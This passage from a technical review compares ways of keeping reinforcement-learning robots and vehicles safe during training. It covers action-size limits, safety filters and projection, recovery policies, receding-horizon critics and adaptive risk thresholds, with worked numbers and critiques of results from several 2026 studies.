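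Part of the problem comes from measuring action size from zero. A designer could instead limit how far the thrust may depart from 9.8 N, much as some systems limit corrections to an existing controller. If the thrust had to stay within 2 N of that value, an untrained policy could not make the drone fall as fast. But the drone would still need a metre to stop a descent of 2 m/s, and the centre of the allowed range would have to change whenever the drone picked up a load.

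### A car that cannot brake

A car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 m ahead must slow down by at least 6.7 m/s every second to stop in time.

| Limit on braking (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 | Stops after 25 m |
| 4 | Hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s |
| 2 | Hits the obstacle at 16.7 m/s |

In emergency braking, a tighter limit can raise both the real damage and the product of failure rate and action size. Suppose lowering the limit from 8 m/s² to 4 m/s² raises the share of emergencies that end in a collision from 5% to 60%. The product then rises from 0.4 to 2.4. Halving the limit lowers the product only if the failure rate less than doubles. A rule that lowers the limit after failures would weaken the brakes again after the extra collisions.

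The obvious remedy is to limit the car's speed but not its braking. At 10 m/s, even a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within 12.5 m. RACER's adaptive limit likewise applies only to the target speed, and the car keeps its full steering range. In one simulated drive, Stachowicz and Levine saw the trained policy avoid a likely rollover by steering in the direction of the roll, as expert off-road drivers do. A tight limit on steering could have prevented this recovery.

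Choosing the right quantity to limit therefore solves the problem in many cases, but not all, because low speed can also be dangerous. Other drivers may hit a car from behind if it joins a motorway far below the speed of the traffic.

### Judging each action by its danger

A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if it is dangerous. The filter can increase thrust or braking, so it doesn't rely on small actions being safe.

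Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep an agent's actions safe. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as the output of a backup controller. Action projection moves it to the nearest safe action. Action masking restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses. For example, masking could rescale a thrust range of 0 to 20 N to a safe range of 8 to 12 N, so that an output of 5 N becomes 9 N. This works like an action limit with a minimum as well as a maximum. In tests on a simulated pendulum and drone, all three methods kept the machine safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. The methods used a model of the machine to calculate which actions were safe.

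Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the projection as

Φ(x, u) = the action ũ that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖², subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0.

Here x is the state, u is the proposed action, and s measures danger and is zero or less for safe actions. If a descending drone needs at least 12 N of thrust to stop above the ground, the filter raises a 3 N command to 12 N and leaves a 14 N command unchanged. Hard clipping is the special case where the constraint is |ũ| ≤ T_lim in every state.

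Projection can make learning harder. Commands of 3 N and 11 N both become 12 N and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no sign that 11 N was nearly right. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn its effect from experience. If the filter is part of the policy, training loses the gradient that would move the policy towards the safe actions, which did more harm in their experiments. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. At 0.1 per newton, the penalty is 0.9 for a command of 3 N and 0.1 for a command of 11 N. With suitable remedies, treating the filter as part of the policy worked as well as or better than treating it as part of the environment in a range of tasks.

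Calculating s takes a model of the machine. A designer without one has to estimate the danger instead.

### A recovery policy for risky or unfamiliar actions

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a safety critic to estimate each action's risk of a future violation and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. If either is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over until the main policy proposes an acceptable action.

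The critic does this without an ensemble. For each state and action, one network outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The logistic function converts m into a risk between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1)).

The number ν represents how much evidence supports the estimate. With β = 1 and α = 3, the uncertainty is 0.25 if ν is 2 and 1.0 if ν is 0.5. When the real robot inserts a USB connector, the recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. It would therefore take over when ν is 0.5, however low the risk.

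Shithil and Liu set these thresholds once, using 50 successful and 50 failed trials, and kept them fixed during learning. They also trained the recovery policy beforehand, because a robot that practises recovering near the edge of failure is likely to fail. For the USB task, they trained the recovery policy on 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm out of risky situations.

Each method then trained on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions. Unsafe events included excessive contact force and entering forbidden areas around the motherboard. The table gives averages per session, with success measured over 50 trials of each final policy.

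| Method | Unsafe events in training | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, with no filter | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary safety critic with the same recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, using risk alone | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Using uncertainty more than halved the unsafe events compared with using risk alone, and it also produced a better final policy. The benefit was smaller in simulation. Compared with the ordinary safety critic, the full system cut unsafe events by 30% when the robot pulled a block out of a stack, but by only 13% when it carried a nut to a peg.

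These counts cover entire sessions, so they don't show how many unsafe events came early. The protection before training also required failed trials. If the 50 failed USB trials took place on the real arm, they outnumber the 41 unsafe events that SEVI avoided per session compared with SERL. But the designer has to collect these failures only once, and a person can stage them gently.

The critic also detected only 82% of unsafe USB trials in familiar conditions, and 57% after the experimenters added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu therefore do not guarantee that their method prevents violations.

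### Correcting an action before a fall

The mistake that makes a legged robot fall often happens several steps before the fall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained an ensemble of five critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up for the next H steps. They combined the predictions using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which gives more weight to the pessimistic ones.

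The filter limits how fast the safety score h may fall:

h_next ≥ h − 0.5(h − 0.5).

From a score of 0.9, the next score must be at least 0.7. From 0.3, it must rise to at least 0.4. The filter estimates how the score would respond to a small change in the action, then applies the correction

ũ = u + a · max(0, c − a·u) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

The vector a is the slope of the score with respect to the action, and c is the value that a·u must reach to satisfy the condition. σ is the standard deviation of the ensemble, and λ is a constant set to 1,000. Because the filter uses a formula rather than a search, it is fast enough to run at every step, during and after training.

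Unusually, uncertainty makes the correction smaller, because σ is in the denominator. Suppose the action has one dimension, its slope is 0.01 and the score is 0.2 short. The filter changes the action by 20 units when σ is 0, but by 5.7 when σ is 0.5. When the critics disagree, the pessimistic average may lead the filter to intervene more often, but each intervention is weaker. SEVI, by contrast, hands over control completely in that situation.

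The formula also doesn't limit the size of the corrected action. This helps if the robot needs a strong step to catch itself, but a wrong estimate of the slope could produce a large and harmful movement.

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and tested it with random errors in its actions, sudden pushes and uneven terrain. It succeeded more often than the same learning algorithm without a filter or with a filter that looked only one step ahead. They also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. When the robot was pushed, their critic gave warning about 30 steps before a fall on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, compared with 12 and 17 for SafeFall. At 50 steps a second, that is 0.16 to 0.36 seconds more warning.

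Other figures are harder to interpret. The critic reportedly judged 8% of unsafe episodes on flat ground to be safe and 7% of safe episodes to be unsafe, which would imply an accuracy of about 92%, but its overall accuracy is given as 62%. The best horizon is also unclear, because the text recommends 25 steps but the list of settings gives 5.

A longer horizon was not always safer. At 50 steps the critic became harder to train and often too cautious, and the robot tended to do worse. Another version, which predicted the next state with the simulator's standard physics, sometimes raised alarms on uneven ground when the robot was in little danger.

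All these tests used trained policies. The filter was active during training, but Ju and colleagues do not report how many falls it prevented then. The critic had to learn from falls in the simulator.

### A risk threshold that moves

SEVI's thresholds stay the same throughout training. The preprint *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a threshold that tightens when the environment is about to change faster than the agent can cope with.

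One network summarises recent traffic as a list of numbers, called the context, and another predicts the context ten updates ahead. The distance between the present and predicted contexts, A, measures the coming change. The system compares it with C, a high percentile of past changes after which the agent kept its violation rate acceptably low for 1,000 steps. The permitted risk is then

τ = τ₀ − λ · max(0, A/C − 1),

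where τ₀ is the normal threshold and λ sets how sharply it falls. Suppose that τ₀ is 0.30 and λ is 0.2. A predicted change no larger than C leaves the threshold at 0.30. If the change is 1.5 times C, the threshold falls to 0.20, and the filter rejects an action with an estimated risk of 0.25 that it would previously have allowed. It substitutes the permitted action with the lowest risk, or a cautious fallback if no action passes.

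The filter adaptively limits the risk of an action rather than its size. The agent chooses from a fixed list of discrete actions, so there is no torque or speed range to shrink, and the filter can choose hard braking if that has the lowest estimated risk.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic. The traffic's density, speed and aggressiveness had a 50% chance of changing at every step. One version used the filter, another penalised risky actions in the reward when the predicted change was too large, and the full version did both. Each version trained for 20,000 steps with 10 random seeds.

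| Version | Violations, first 1,000 steps after a change | Violations, 3,000 to 5,000 steps after | Worst 1,000-step period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The full method reduced violations soon after a change by 36%, but the filter alone did better on the other two measures. Changes came about every other step, so the first 1,000 steps after any one change include about 500 other changes. The first two columns therefore measure almost the same thing, as the nearly equal figures for the unprotected car suggest. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that these columns do not measure recovery from a single change.

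The violation rates over time are more relevant to early training, when the full method had a visible advantage that later shrank. However, the experiment did not include a filter with a constant threshold, so it can't show whether adjusting the threshold helped. The preprint also reports no task rewards, and a car that rarely merged could still have a good safety record.

The theoretical guarantee is only that replacing a rejected action does not increase the predicted risk at the next step, provided that the estimate ranks actions correctly up to a bounded error. If the estimate ranks a dangerous action above safer ones, the filter can choose the dangerous action.

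### What each method needs at the start

Danger is hardest to estimate reliably early in training, when the robot has seen few failures. SEVI estimates it from failures and demonstrations collected beforehand, and Ju and colleagues' critic learns from simulated falls. Tomashevskiy's threshold depends on a record of successful recoveries, which a new agent doesn't have. But his risk estimate needs less experience, because it uses distances between cars and the time until a collision.

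A critic that has to learn while the agent is acting may offer little protection. The one in the RACER comparison prevented only about 15% of the standard algorithm's failures on flat ground.

Limiting action size assumes only that small actions are safer. An engineer can often check this before training by asking what the machine does when its commands are zero. It is much harder to check a learned critic in every state that an untrained policy might reach.

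The two methods also fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. If a filter blocks 60% of dangerous actions and a size limit reduces the damage from the rest to a third, together they leave 0.4 × 1/3, or about 13%, of the original damage. This assumes that small actions are safer and that the filter's misses are not concentrated among the most damaging actions.

A size limit applied after the filter can undo the filter's correction, for example by cutting thrust to 11 N when the filter has raised it to 12 N to save the drone. Putting both conditions into one projection doesn't help, because no thrust is both at least 12 N and at most 11 N. A designer could apply the adaptive limit only to the learning policy and let the filter's corrections go up to a high fixed limit. The policy would then have little force available early in training, but the drone could still recover, and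 the fixed limit would restrict any correction based on a bad estimate. None of the three 2026 studies compared its filter with and without a size limit, so the benefit of this arrangement is untested.
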